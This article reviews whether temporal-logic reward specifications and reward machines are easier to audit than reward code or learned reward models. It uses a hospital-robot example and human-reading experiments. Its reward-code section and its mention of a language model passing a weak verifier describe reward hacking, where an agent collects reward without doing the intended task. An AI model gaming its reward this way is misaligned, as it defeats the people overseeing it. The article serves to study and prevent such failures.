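# Are logical objectives easier to audit than reward code or learned reward models?

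## Three ways to write down what an agent is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step the software, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The return is the total reward over a run. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as learning the policy with the highest expected return. Many systems also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a number slightly below 1. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

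Someone has to program an agent's reward, even when the agent acts in the real world (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Machines*). A mistake in that program can lead the agent to learn the wrong behavior.

Designers can specify an agent's reward as a logical formula or small automaton, as ordinary reward code, or as a learned reward model, which is a neural network trained to reproduce human judgements. In an audit, somebody other than the author examines the specification to establish what earns the agent reward and whether that is what people wanted. Many researchers who work with logic think logical objectives are the easiest to inspect. A small example shows what a reviewer has to look at in each form. A hospital robot must collect a blood sample, take it to the laboratory and never enter the ward.

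### The task as a formula

A formula is written in terms of propositions, which are named yes-or-no facts about a state. The robot's task uses three: `sample` is true when a tube is in the robot's tray, `lab` when the robot is inside the laboratory, and `ward` when it is inside the ward. A labelling function takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true in it. This function may be a few lines of code that compare the robot's position with a floor plan, or it may be a trained model. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that must always greet people warmly, which requires a function that decides whether a message was a warm greeting.

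Running the labelling function over a trajectory gives a trace, which lists the propositions that are true at each step. A formula can describe the robot only through these labels, which *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) calls "the only channel" between a specification and the environment.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with the ordinary connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not), and adds four operators about time:

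- F p, "eventually": p is true at this step or at some later one.
- G p, "always": p is true at this step and at every later one.
- X p, "next": p is true at the step after this one.
- p U q, "until": q is true at this step or some later one, and p is true at every step before that. For example, ¬lab U sample keeps the robot out of the laboratory until it has a tube.

Textbook LTL applies to endless traces. Bacchiani uses a version for finite ones, because training episodes stop, and there X p is always false at the last step. The robot's runs are finite too. Its task becomes:

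F(sample ∧ F lab) ∧ G ¬ward

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. F lab is true at a step if the robot is in the laboratory then or later. So sample ∧ F lab is true at a step if a tube is also in the tray at that step. The outer F requires at least one such step, and G ¬ward requires the robot to stay out of the ward throughout.

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends this to measured quantities. Its basic statements are comparisons such as "the distance d to the ward is at least 2 metres", and its operators carry time bounds, so G[0,600](d ≥ 2) requires the agent to stay at least 2 metres from the ward for the first 600 seconds. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that STL also gives each run a number, called its robustness, which measures by how much the run meets or misses the formula. Here the robustness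 is the smallest value of d − 2 during the interval, so a closest approach of 2.5 metres gives 0.5 and one of 1.5 metres gives −0.5.

Brackets can change the meaning of an LTL formula. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate LTL with an office robot that must never visit the conference room while it is occupied. In the G notation, their clause for this is G busy ⇒ ¬C, without brackets. Under the usual convention, G binds more tightly than the arrow, so the clause means that if the room is busy at every step, the robot is not in it at the first step. A robot that starts in the storage room and drives into a busy meeting one move later would satisfy it. The intended clause is G(busy ⇒ ¬C).

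The hospital formula is bracketed correctly, but it doesn't require the sample to be on board when the robot reaches the laboratory. In a six-step run with the trace {}, {sample}, {sample}, {}, {}, {lab}, the robot picks up a tube at the second step, the tube slides off the tray at the fourth, and the robot arrives with nothing. F(sample ∧ F lab) is still true, because `sample` is true at the second step and the robot visits the laboratory later. The robot has also stayed out of the ward, so the whole formula is true.

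The shorter formula F(sample ∧ lab) ∧ G ¬ward fixes the flaw. It requires at least one step at which the tube is in the tray while the robot is in the laboratory, so the six-step run does not satisfy it. An audit should catch this sort of flaw, but it is probably easy to miss, because the original formula follows the English instruction clause by clause and a reader who knows what the robot is for will tend to assume the missing condition.

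Flaws of this kind have occurred in practice. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a language model that earned reward when its output was accepted by a verifier, a program that checks other programs against a formal specification. For one problem, on packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative. The verifier worked correctly, but the specification was so weak that the model could satisfy it without solving the problem.

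### The same task as a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the labels one step at a time, moves between a few states and outputs a reward on each move. The robot's machine has four states. It begins in *start*, and an episode ends when it reaches *done* or *violated*.

| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | ward | violated | 0 |
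| start | sample and lab, no ward | done | 1 |
| start | sample, no lab, no ward | collected | 0 |
| start | anything else | start | 0 |
| collected | ward | violated | 0 |
| collected | lab, no ward | done | 1 |
| collected | anything else | collected | 0 |

The states serve as a memory. A robot standing in the laboratory with an empty tray earns 1 if the machine is in *collected* and nothing if it is in *start*. The robot's situation and the machine state together determine the reward, which allows standard learning algorithms to work with such tasks.

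The table and the formula agree only because the episode ends on delivery. If the robot kept working and crossed the ward an hour later, the formula would be false for that run, but the machine would already have given the reward.

The machine also has the dropped-tube problem, because the move from *collected* to *done* doesn't check `sample`. This pattern is common. In the running example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent on a grid must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine for this task has the same structure: a first state, a state for "has been to the coffee machine", and an end state with a reward of 1 for reaching the office. The omission does no harm there, because the agent can only move in four directions and cannot put the coffee down. In a hospital, where a tube can slide off a tray, the same pattern rewards the agent for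 arriving without the tube.

### Reward code, and a network trained on comparisons

Most reinforcement learning uses neither formulas nor automata. A programmer writes a function that returns a number for each move:

```python
def reward(prev, now):
    # prev and now are the states before and after one move
    if now.in_ward:
        return -10.0
    if now.in_lab and now.has_sample:
        return 10.0
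    # progress bonus: 0.1 per metre gained on the next target
    target = LAB if now.has_sample else PICKUP
    gain = dist(prev.pos, target) - dist(now.pos, target)
    return 0.1 * max(gain, 0.0)
```

The episode again stops at the ward or on delivery. This version handles the tube correctly, because the robot earns the 10 points only if it is in the laboratory and has the sample at the same moment. The problem is the progress bonus, a form of reward shaping, which is extra reward that speeds up learning by guiding the agent before its first successful delivery. The last line rewards every metre gained but has no penalty for a metre lost. Suppose the robot moves one metre per step, the whole route is 60 metres, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and there is no discounting. A prompt delivery earns about 16 points. A robot that rolls one metre forward and one metre back for the whole episode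 earns 50.

Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming, because the agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a drone earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. The robot's problem has a known fix. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that adding a bonus of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged, where s and s′ are the states before and after the move and φ is any function of the state. If φ is minus a tenth of the distance the robot still has to travel, a step back loses roughly the reward that a step forward gained, so the robot gains nothing by rocking back and forth.

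To train a learned reward model, staff watch pairs of short clips of the robot and pick the better one. A network gives each clip a score R, and training adjusts the network's weights until the scores predict the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the model's probability that people prefer A to B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If a clip of a clean delivery scores 2.0 and a clip of a short cut through the ward scores 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose the delivery 82% of the time. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, here about 0.2 if people chose the delivery and 1.7 if they chose the short cut.

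Designers turn to this method when preferences are hard to put into rules. The result is a table of weights in which no entry stands for the ward. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which trains such a model on whole trajectories, notes that the network learns only implicitly how much weight people give to each consideration. A reviewer of the hospital model could not look up whether it penalises going through the ward. If every clip that went through the ward was also slow, the network may have learned to penalise slowness instead. If no clip showed a tube sliding off the tray, the comparisons don't determine how the model scores that event.

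### The claim that reviewers can read logic

A one-line formula is appealing by comparison. An early version of the argument appears in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), which infers a formula from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward function, partly because human instructors can find reward functions hard to understand and correct. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) make the fullest case in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*. They had two robot arms cook and serve hot dogs, with rewards derived from temporal logic, and wrote that their method "makes the reward generation process easily interpretable", meaning that a person can easily see what the reward represents and how to improve it. They expect this to bring the system's objective closer to human intent and so reduce reward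 hacking. Part of their reasoning is that the language is close to plain English.

Recent papers still make this claim. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) state in passing that "The structure of an RM [reward machine] is interpretable". In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) have language models write the reward machines and report that the results are easy to interpret and modify. Alamdari and colleagues extend the point to audits of deployed systems, where the structure of formal specifications is supposed to make monitoring interpretable. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who introduced reward machines, wrote of making the reward function visible, but they meant visible to the learning algorithm, which can exploit the structure to learn from fewer trials.

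People who write reward code make nearly the same claim for programs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends rewards that a program can compute wherever the task allows it, because engineers can reason about what a known computation pushes the model toward. Supporters of logic and supporters of code therefore both have some grounds for saying that learned reward models are harder to audit. The hospital example doesn't show whether a formula is easier to audit than ten lines of Python, because the formula and the code each contain one serious flaw in plain view.

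Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence behind the claim that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". They judged 25 of the 38 results to be on topic, meaning that the paper made this claim. Three of the 25 cited social-science work to support their approach to interpretability, and none used findings from such work in its method. None tested the claim on people other than its authors.

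One search of one database is a small sample, and zero out of 25 would be unsurprising even if one such paper in ten did contain a test. The count doesn't settle whether the claim is true, but it does show that the field had been repeating it without checking before Siu and colleagues ran their own reading experiment. The same habit appears in work on explainable AI more broadly. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the earlier count, found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run some form of human study. Keyword filters will have missed some studies, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

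Part of the difficulty is the word "interpretable". Siu and colleagues observe that formal-methods researchers seem to call a specification interpretable when most or all of its numbers have a meaning and it is not too long. The hospital formula meets both conditions, but they describe only its text. A reader can understand every symbol in the formula and still not see that it rewards a robot with an empty tray.

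### What a full audit has to establish

Alamdari and colleagues, in their review of AI auditing, take up the argument that audits need explicit, verifiable criteria rather than vague verdicts that a system is "fair" or "safe". An audit of an agent's objective has to establish five things, whichever of the three forms the objective takes. With a learned reward model, though, an auditor can read only the weights and the comparisons used to train it.

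1. The text ranks behaviour as the stakeholders do. Of any two runs, the one that scores higher should be the one that nurses, patients and laboratory staff would prefer. The dropped tube is a failure here. So is a tie that nobody would accept: the reward machine pays 0 to a robot that stays parked and also 0 to one that drives through the ward. Engineers call this validation, the question of whether the objective is the right one.

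2. Its symbols mean what they seem to. The label `sample` might come from a weight sensor that a spanner in the tray would also trigger, and `ward` from a floor plan that predates a rebuilding. Parac and colleagues describe real-world labelling functions as inherently noisy. Creus Castanver and colleagues implement theirs as Python code, so a reviewer of one of their reward machines has a program to read as well. The field `now.in_ward` in the reward code raises exactly the same question.

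3. The reward paid matches the text. A formula pays nothing by itself. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes the usual route: researchers turn the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, and then construct a reward function that fixes when, where and how much to pay. An error at any stage leaves the formula looking correct while the agent learns from something else. The policy optimises the reward that somebody implemented, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts it, and not the one the designer had in mind.

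4. Training used that reward. Creus Castanver and colleagues add the machine's reward to whatever the environment already pays, so the machine alone does not show the whole signal. In other systems, Bacchiani notes, the formula is only a monitor beside the learner and never touches the reward. A reviewer needs records to tell these cases apart. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes logging test results together with the identity and version of each checker, so that an outside party can reconstruct the reward and replay the decision.

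5. The trained agent behaves accordingly. This is verification, the question of whether a system meets its objective as written. Even a sound reward can produce a bad policy, because the agent may learn poorly or may exploit a bug in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the reward and the constraints of the environment as jointly specifying the task, with a fuzzy boundary between flaws in one and flaws in the other. A good test record can mislead as well. Bacchiani shows that a policy can satisfy a formula without ever meeting the situation that one of its clauses is about. If the hospital tests its robot only while the ward doors are shut, G ¬ward will be true of every run, whatever the robot would do with the doors open.

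## How well people read temporal logic formulas

To decide whether a formula captures what the hospital wants, an auditor has to work out which runs it allows. Most experiments on how well people do this with temporal logic come from two groups, one at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one at Brown University with collaborators elsewhere. The Brown group mainly tested whether people know what a formula means. The Lincoln Laboratory group tested something closer to an auditor's job, whether people can tell if a specification is good enough for its purpose, and its participants did worse.

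### Judging whether a specification guarantees a win

After their literature search, Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 adults. They recruited from an MIT volunteer pool that includes the general public, and emailed formal-methods groups other than their own to find experts. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods, based on self-ratings that the researchers lowered when a participant's written explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as mistaking everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

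Each participant saw the starting layout of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification that limited what the blue team could do. Blue won by bringing the flag home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because some plan that met it would lose.

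Participants first worked through instructions and practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorer earned another $25. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting, and appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

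On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 62 participants, the margin of error puts the true average between about 40% and 50%. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, and the participants as a group did no better than that.

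The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English text, and several wrote that it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out. But if unfamiliar symbols had been the main obstacle, participants should have scored higher with the English version. The length and nesting of a specification had no significant effect on accuracy either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex ones, and all of them were short compared with specifications for real robot tasks.

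People more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure suggests that familiarity accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in people's ranking. Experts chose each of the three answers about as often as novices did, with no significant difference between the groups.

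### Affirmation bias

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, meaning that people tended to judge a specification valid whether or not it was.

One likely cause is that showing a specification is valid takes more work than showing it is invalid. A reader can show that it is invalid by finding a single permitted plan that loses, but has to rule out every such plan to show that it is valid. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants did neither, and stopped after finding one plan that met the specification and won. They also cite older psychology research finding that people take longer to process negative information than positive information and tend to avoid the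 effort.

A reviewer who reads this way would miss the flaw in the hospital formula. They would picture a successful delivery, see that the formula holds for that run, and approve it without looking for the run in which the tube slides off the tray.

A reviewer with this bias can still have high overall accuracy. If 5 of every 100 specifications sent for review are flawed, someone who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the flawed ones. The share of flawed specifications an auditor catches therefore matters more than overall accuracy, and this is where participants in the experiment were weakest.

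Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. They were more confident when correct, but by only 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident throughout, with no significant difference between their confidence when right and when wrong, though a larger group might show one. These results give no evidence that an organisation could identify unreliable approvals by asking experts how sure they were.

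### Asking readers to draw example runs

A natural remedy is to have reviewers work through concrete runs before they answer. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, 2024) tested this with 55 participants. It is the closest study to a replication of the first experiment, but with a simpler game, fewer possible answers and longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols). In the game, the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants judged ten pairs of map and specification as either "valid" or "invalid".

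The researchers compared three groups. The control group read each specification and answered. The other two groups had to draw trajectories on the map first. To answer "valid", they had to draw three trajectories that met the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that met it and lost. In one of these two groups, a program checked each trajectory against the formula and rejected any that violated it. A person who failed three times in a row could give up and guess, but the researchers counted these guesses as wrong.

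| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control, reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with automatic feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Accuracy rose from 45% in the first experiment mostly because participants chose between two answers instead of three. They beat random guessing by about 12 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the second. The researchers also excluded eight people who gave up, for example by rushing through the questions, which probably raised the averages somewhat.

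In the group without feedback, 34% of the submitted trajectories broke the specification, although the instructions told people to submit only ones that met it. Some were off by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the formula. In the group with feedback, a checking program rejected such trajectories, 108 of 506 in all. Yet accuracy barely changed, so mistakes about single trajectories were probably not what limited people's accuracy.

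Participants could use the program to check whether a particular trajectory met the formula, but not whether the formula also allowed a losing trajectory they had not thought of. On the invalid specifications, Hurley and colleagues found that people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that met the formula than people who answered correctly. Someone who draws three winning trajectories that meet the formula has understood it well enough to follow it, and may take them as proof that it is valid. Some of the people who correctly answered "invalid" had supported their answer with a losing trajectory that the formula forbids, which does not show that the formula is invalid.

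One participant used a better method and looked for the worst behaviour the rules allowed, as the question requires: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Only six participants explicitly described thinking about both safety and reaching the goal.

After the exclusions, each group had about 14 people, and with scores this variable, a study of that size would usually miss a gain smaller than about 15 points, so drawing trajectories might still help modestly. The experiment also lasted only one session, while many studies that show clear benefits from this style of teaching ran for a semester or longer. Feedback did make the task more bearable. Of the 14 people who complained of confusion or frustration, eight had drawn trajectories without feedback and only one had drawn them with it.

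The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear, as people's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The smaller sample may have hidden an effect, or the bias may depend on how researchers pose the question. Reviewers may therefore not all lean towards approval to the same degree.

### Common misreadings of linear temporal logic

Both experiments measured how often people were wrong about a whole specification, but gave only hints about what they had misunderstood. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied the misunderstandings themselves. The project began at a research talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and nobody noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic.

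The study had four rounds. In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote translation questions and answered one another's, and their answers gave a first list of likely errors. The later rounds tested that list with 57 students in 2021, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and said whether a trace satisfied a formula. The propositions were simple, such as whether a red, green or blue light was on.

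| Readers | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing temporal logic formulas was much harder than reading them. This is reassuring for auditors, who mostly read formulas, but worrying for the people who write them, since even the researchers got more than a quarter of theirs wrong.

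The reading scores may also overstate how well people understand the formulas. A person can translate Red U Green word for word as "red is on until green is on" without knowing exactly what U requires. The researchers added the trace questions for this reason, since readers must settle on one meaning to answer them.

**Weak until.** Suppose the red light is on at every step and the blue light never comes on:

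{red}, {red}, {red}, {red}, and so on for ever.

The formula Red U Blue is false of this trace because U requires blue to come on at some point. Many readers think it is true because red has stayed on for as long as blue has stayed off. They are reading U as "weak until", which does not require blue ever to come on. On the trace questions, this mistake accounted for 29 wrong answers from the 57 students in 2021 and nine from the 11 students in 2022. Two researchers also made it, although each researcher saw only four of the nine trace questions.

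The same misreading would matter in the hospital. The formula ¬lab U sample keeps the robot out of the laboratory until it has a tube, but also requires it to get one eventually, so a robot that stays at its charger all day violates the formula. A reviewer who reads U as "weak until" would think that staying put was acceptable, and could miss that the formula requires a pick-up even on a day with no samples to collect.

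**Implicit always.** A formula with no temporal operator at the front applies only to the first step. Consider Red ⇒ X X X Red, which means "if red is on now, it is on three steps from now", and the trace

{}, {red}, {}, {}, {}, and so on with every light off.

Red is off at the first step, so the "if" part is false there and the whole formula is true. Many readers instead take the formula to mean "whenever red is on, it is on three steps later", as if it had a G in front. They see red at the second step, don't find it at the fifth, and call the formula false. Most of the reading errors of this type in the last two rounds came from this formula.

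Leaving out a G was also the most common error in writing, and it happened at least once on every writing question in every round. Readers added a missing operator more often than they overlooked one that was there. An audit can therefore miss the error. If an author means "always" but forgets the G, and the reviewer supplies it without noticing, both will think the formula is correct, while the agent trains on one that constrains only the first step.

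**Until as a stopping point.** Some readers think that x U y requires x to stop when y begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) traces this mistake to ordinary English. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then goes off, but in LTL it may keep running. With ¬lab U sample, a reader who makes this mistake would expect the robot to be inside the laboratory when it gets the tube, and would wrongly reject the trace {}, {sample}, {lab}.

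**Reading "eventually" as "the first time".** Asked to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state", several participants in the 2021 and 2022 rounds wrote F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red), which they took to mean that red comes on and is never on again. But F can refer to any step, not just the first one where red is on. The trace {red}, {}, {red}, {}, with red off from then on, satisfies the formula because its third step meets the condition, even though the light is on twice. Twelve students in 2021, three in 2022 and two formal-methods researchers made this error. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

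These readers did better than the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment because they had studied LTL, chose between only two answers on the trace questions, and had to judge one trace rather than every trace a formula allows. Siu and colleagues re-analysed the trace answers and found a similar lean towards approval. Participants were generally right more often than wrong, and the only non-significant difference involved traces that violated the formula.

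The Brown study is limited because three of its four rounds used students from the same course at the same university, and because participants saw abstract formulas with no system to apply them to and no software to test them. Software would not have caught every error, though, because a verification tool finds no conflict between a formula and a system that are wrong in the same way.

### Earlier experiments with Z

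Concern about people misreading formal logic is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, a software specification language built on set theory and ordinary logic. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, these experts did not always reason logically about what they read, and often fell back on habits from everyday language. One such habit is matching bias, in which people treat a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule. Given a rule about tubes and wards, for example, they would look at cases involving tubes and wards and neglect other cases that could also break the rule.

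Vinter's participants were also more likely to reason informally when a specification referred to things in the real world. This is one reason to expect reviewers of the hospital formula to overlook its missing condition. Readers have less background knowledge to fill in gaps with when a formula describes coloured lights, which the Brown researchers used.

Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training or familiarity with the notation. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Participants in Vinter's experiments were also biased towards accepting specifications, as were those in the capture-the-flag experiment.

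A later study, *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014), had more encouraging results. Twenty-five students in the last third of a course on writing and reading Z took an untimed online test. They correctly answered 89% of the questions about symbols, 79% of those about implications ("if A then B") and 63% of those about incomplete operations, whose specifications do not cover every situation that can arise.

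The implication score also depended on how the formula was built. Students got 83% right when there was a single implication, almost the same when it was rewritten with "not" and "or", and 66% when one implication sat inside another. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that their participants knew Z well enough for the rest of the study, which asked about preferred writing styles. The weaker scores matter more for an audit, because an auditor's main task is to notice what a specification leaves uncovered. That is harder than recognising symbols, and it is where these students struggled most.

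### Teaching tools and newer experiments

The Brown researchers and their collaborators have turned their list of misreadings into a free online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes its multiple-choice questions, in which each wrong option matches a known misreading. If a learner keeps choosing options of one type, the tutor explains that misreading and sets more questions on it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The implicit "always" was the most common error, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. This supports the earlier finding with a wider set of learners, although the same research group wrote the questions. These figures do not measure whether the tutor corrects the misreadings.

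*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser game in which the player casts spells to defeat monsters. Each spell works only if a temporal logic formula is true of the sequence of events so far, so the player has to read formulas to win. The formulas use both past and future operators.

Some results suggest that untrained people can handle temporal logic, given the right tool. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a system for querying an agent's behaviour in a finite-trace version of LTL. Participants with no training in logic learned to express behaviour as queries and to understand the results. The two main sources of error were confusion about spatial relations, such as which car was behind which, and constraints on the agent's path, which some participants did not understand and mostly ignored. Constraints are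 the most important part of a safety specification for a reviewer to check. The task was also easier than an audit, because participants asked for examples of a behaviour and did not have to decide whether a formula rules out every bad behaviour.

Language models now write many formulas from English, so more people are checking formulas they could not have written. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats this as a central problem, because people without training in formal methods struggle to tell whether a valid formula matches the original requirement. In the paper, models explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula covers. The paper also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Restating STL in English did not raise accuracy in the capture-the-flag results, which is some reason for caution. An explanation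 tied to the requirement may do better, but a model that misinterpreted the requirement could still write a fluent explanation of the wrong formula.

People can also judge examples instead of reading the formula. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that starts from several candidate formulas for the same English description. It finds traces that satisfy some candidates but not others and asks the user to accept or reject each one. PICK drops a candidate once it has conflicted with two of the user's answers.

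Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on 50 crowdworkers, who were not expected to know LTL, using three descriptions of coloured lights. One was "red is on in exactly one state", which formal-methods researchers had struggled with before. The candidates were correct and incorrect formulas that people with LTL training had written in two earlier studies. The crowdworkers judged traces without seeing the formulas, with a median of 8 to 13 traces per problem, and ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56%). In the earlier studies, the trained participants wrote a correct formula 43% and 44% of the time. The crowdworkers did clearly better only on the "exactly one state" description, and the differences on the other two were not significant. The comparison also favours PICK, because the correct formula was always among its candidates, while the trained participants had to write one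 from scratch.

Prasad and colleagues studied two other formal notations, regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of text strings) and access-control policies (rules for who may do what to a resource). One group of 50 people chose from a list of candidates just by reading them, while another judged examples with the candidates hidden.

| Notation | Correct, reading the candidates | Correct, judging examples |
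|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, four problems | 22%, 62%, 26%, 50% | 72%, 84%, 66%, 58% |
| Access-control policies, three problems | 40%, 46%, 46% | 70%, 66%, 64% |

The gains were significant on three of the four regular-expression problems and one of the three policy problems. A third group saw both the candidates and the examples, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw only examples. In these tests, reading the formal text gave no measurable benefit once people had good examples to judge.

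One regular-expression problem resembled an audit: participants needed a pattern for valid calendar dates, but none of the four candidates was correct. Of the 50 people who only read the candidates, 32 chose one of them, 13 correctly rejected all four and five were unsure. This result is consistent with affirmation bias, although a list of options also encourages people to pick one. Among those who judged examples, about two-thirds correctly rejected all four patterns.

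Examples can also bring out requirements that people have not stated. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user knows what a pick-up and delivery task should look like but cannot write it in temporal logic. The user accepts a run with a pick-up followed by a delivery and rejects one in which both happen in the same step. When asked whether anything is missing, the user adds that a delivery should follow each pick-up. The learning program then proposes formulas and looks for runs on which they differ. One candidate, G(pickup ⇒ F X deliver), allows a run with two pick-ups in a row before a delivery, and the user rejects that run. The user had never mentioned a rule against double pick-ups, and someone reading the candidate formula could easily have approved it.

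### How far the results carry over to an audit

These experiments used small, artificial tasks, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. Real specifications are often longer, which should make them harder to read, but an auditor could consult colleagues, run software, and spend more than the roughly two minutes per case that the control group spent in the drawing experiment. The game scenarios were also new to all the participants. A hospital pharmacist or ward manager would know the setting, although Vinter's results suggest that familiarity causes errors of its own.

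Both Lincoln Laboratory experiments used a winning condition that a computer could check, so every question had a definite right answer. In practice, an auditor has to compare a formula with wishes that nobody has fully written down. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people cannot validate a specification against a goal as simple as the one in these experiments, they will do worse with a complicated one. That seems likely, though people may be better at recognising harm to a patient than at applying the rules of an unfamiliar game.

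Most of the participants were not experts, because the researchers wanted to know whether ordinary users of robots could check the rules those robots follow. An organisation that commissions an audit would presumably hire someone with training, but the evidence on trained readers of STL is thin. The first experiment included 13 and the second seven, and they showed a small advantage at best. Siu and colleagues point out that formal-methods experts rarely practise this kind of checking by hand, and that people used to finding broken rules might do better, though neither experiment tested this.

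The task was hard because readers had to consider every permitted plan, but this requirement was fair. A learning agent searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and may well find a plan the reviewer did not imagine. Scores on single-trace questions are therefore weaker evidence about auditing, even though they come from better-trained readers and look more reassuring.

The largest gap in this evidence is that no participants in the LTL and STL experiments read the same objective written as reward code. The English and decision-tree versions in the capture-the-flag experiment don't fill this gap, because they expressed the same logic in another notation. An accuracy of 45% is good evidence that people without special training find STL specifications hard to validate, but the same people might have scored 30% or 60% on ten lines of Python. The closest available comparison is an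 experiment that compared readers of Z with readers of Java, although Z is not a temporal logic.

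## What the symbols refer to: the code beneath a formula

Participants in the reading experiments were told whether a red light was on. An auditor of the hospital robot has to check the detectors that somebody wrote or trained for `sample`, `lab` and `ward`, because a formula that is correct on paper can reward the wrong behaviour if one of those detectors is wrong.

### From the building to the automaton

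Suppose ceiling cameras in the ward are used to detect a marker on the robot. Software computes a number from each image, such as the probability that the marker is in view, and compares it with a cut-off to get a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, the labelling function includes `ward` in that step's label. The reward machine then makes its transition based on the label.

Because the reward machine receives only the label, a robot that blocks a bed or wakes a patient earns the same reward as one that doesn't, unless a proposition covers that behavior.

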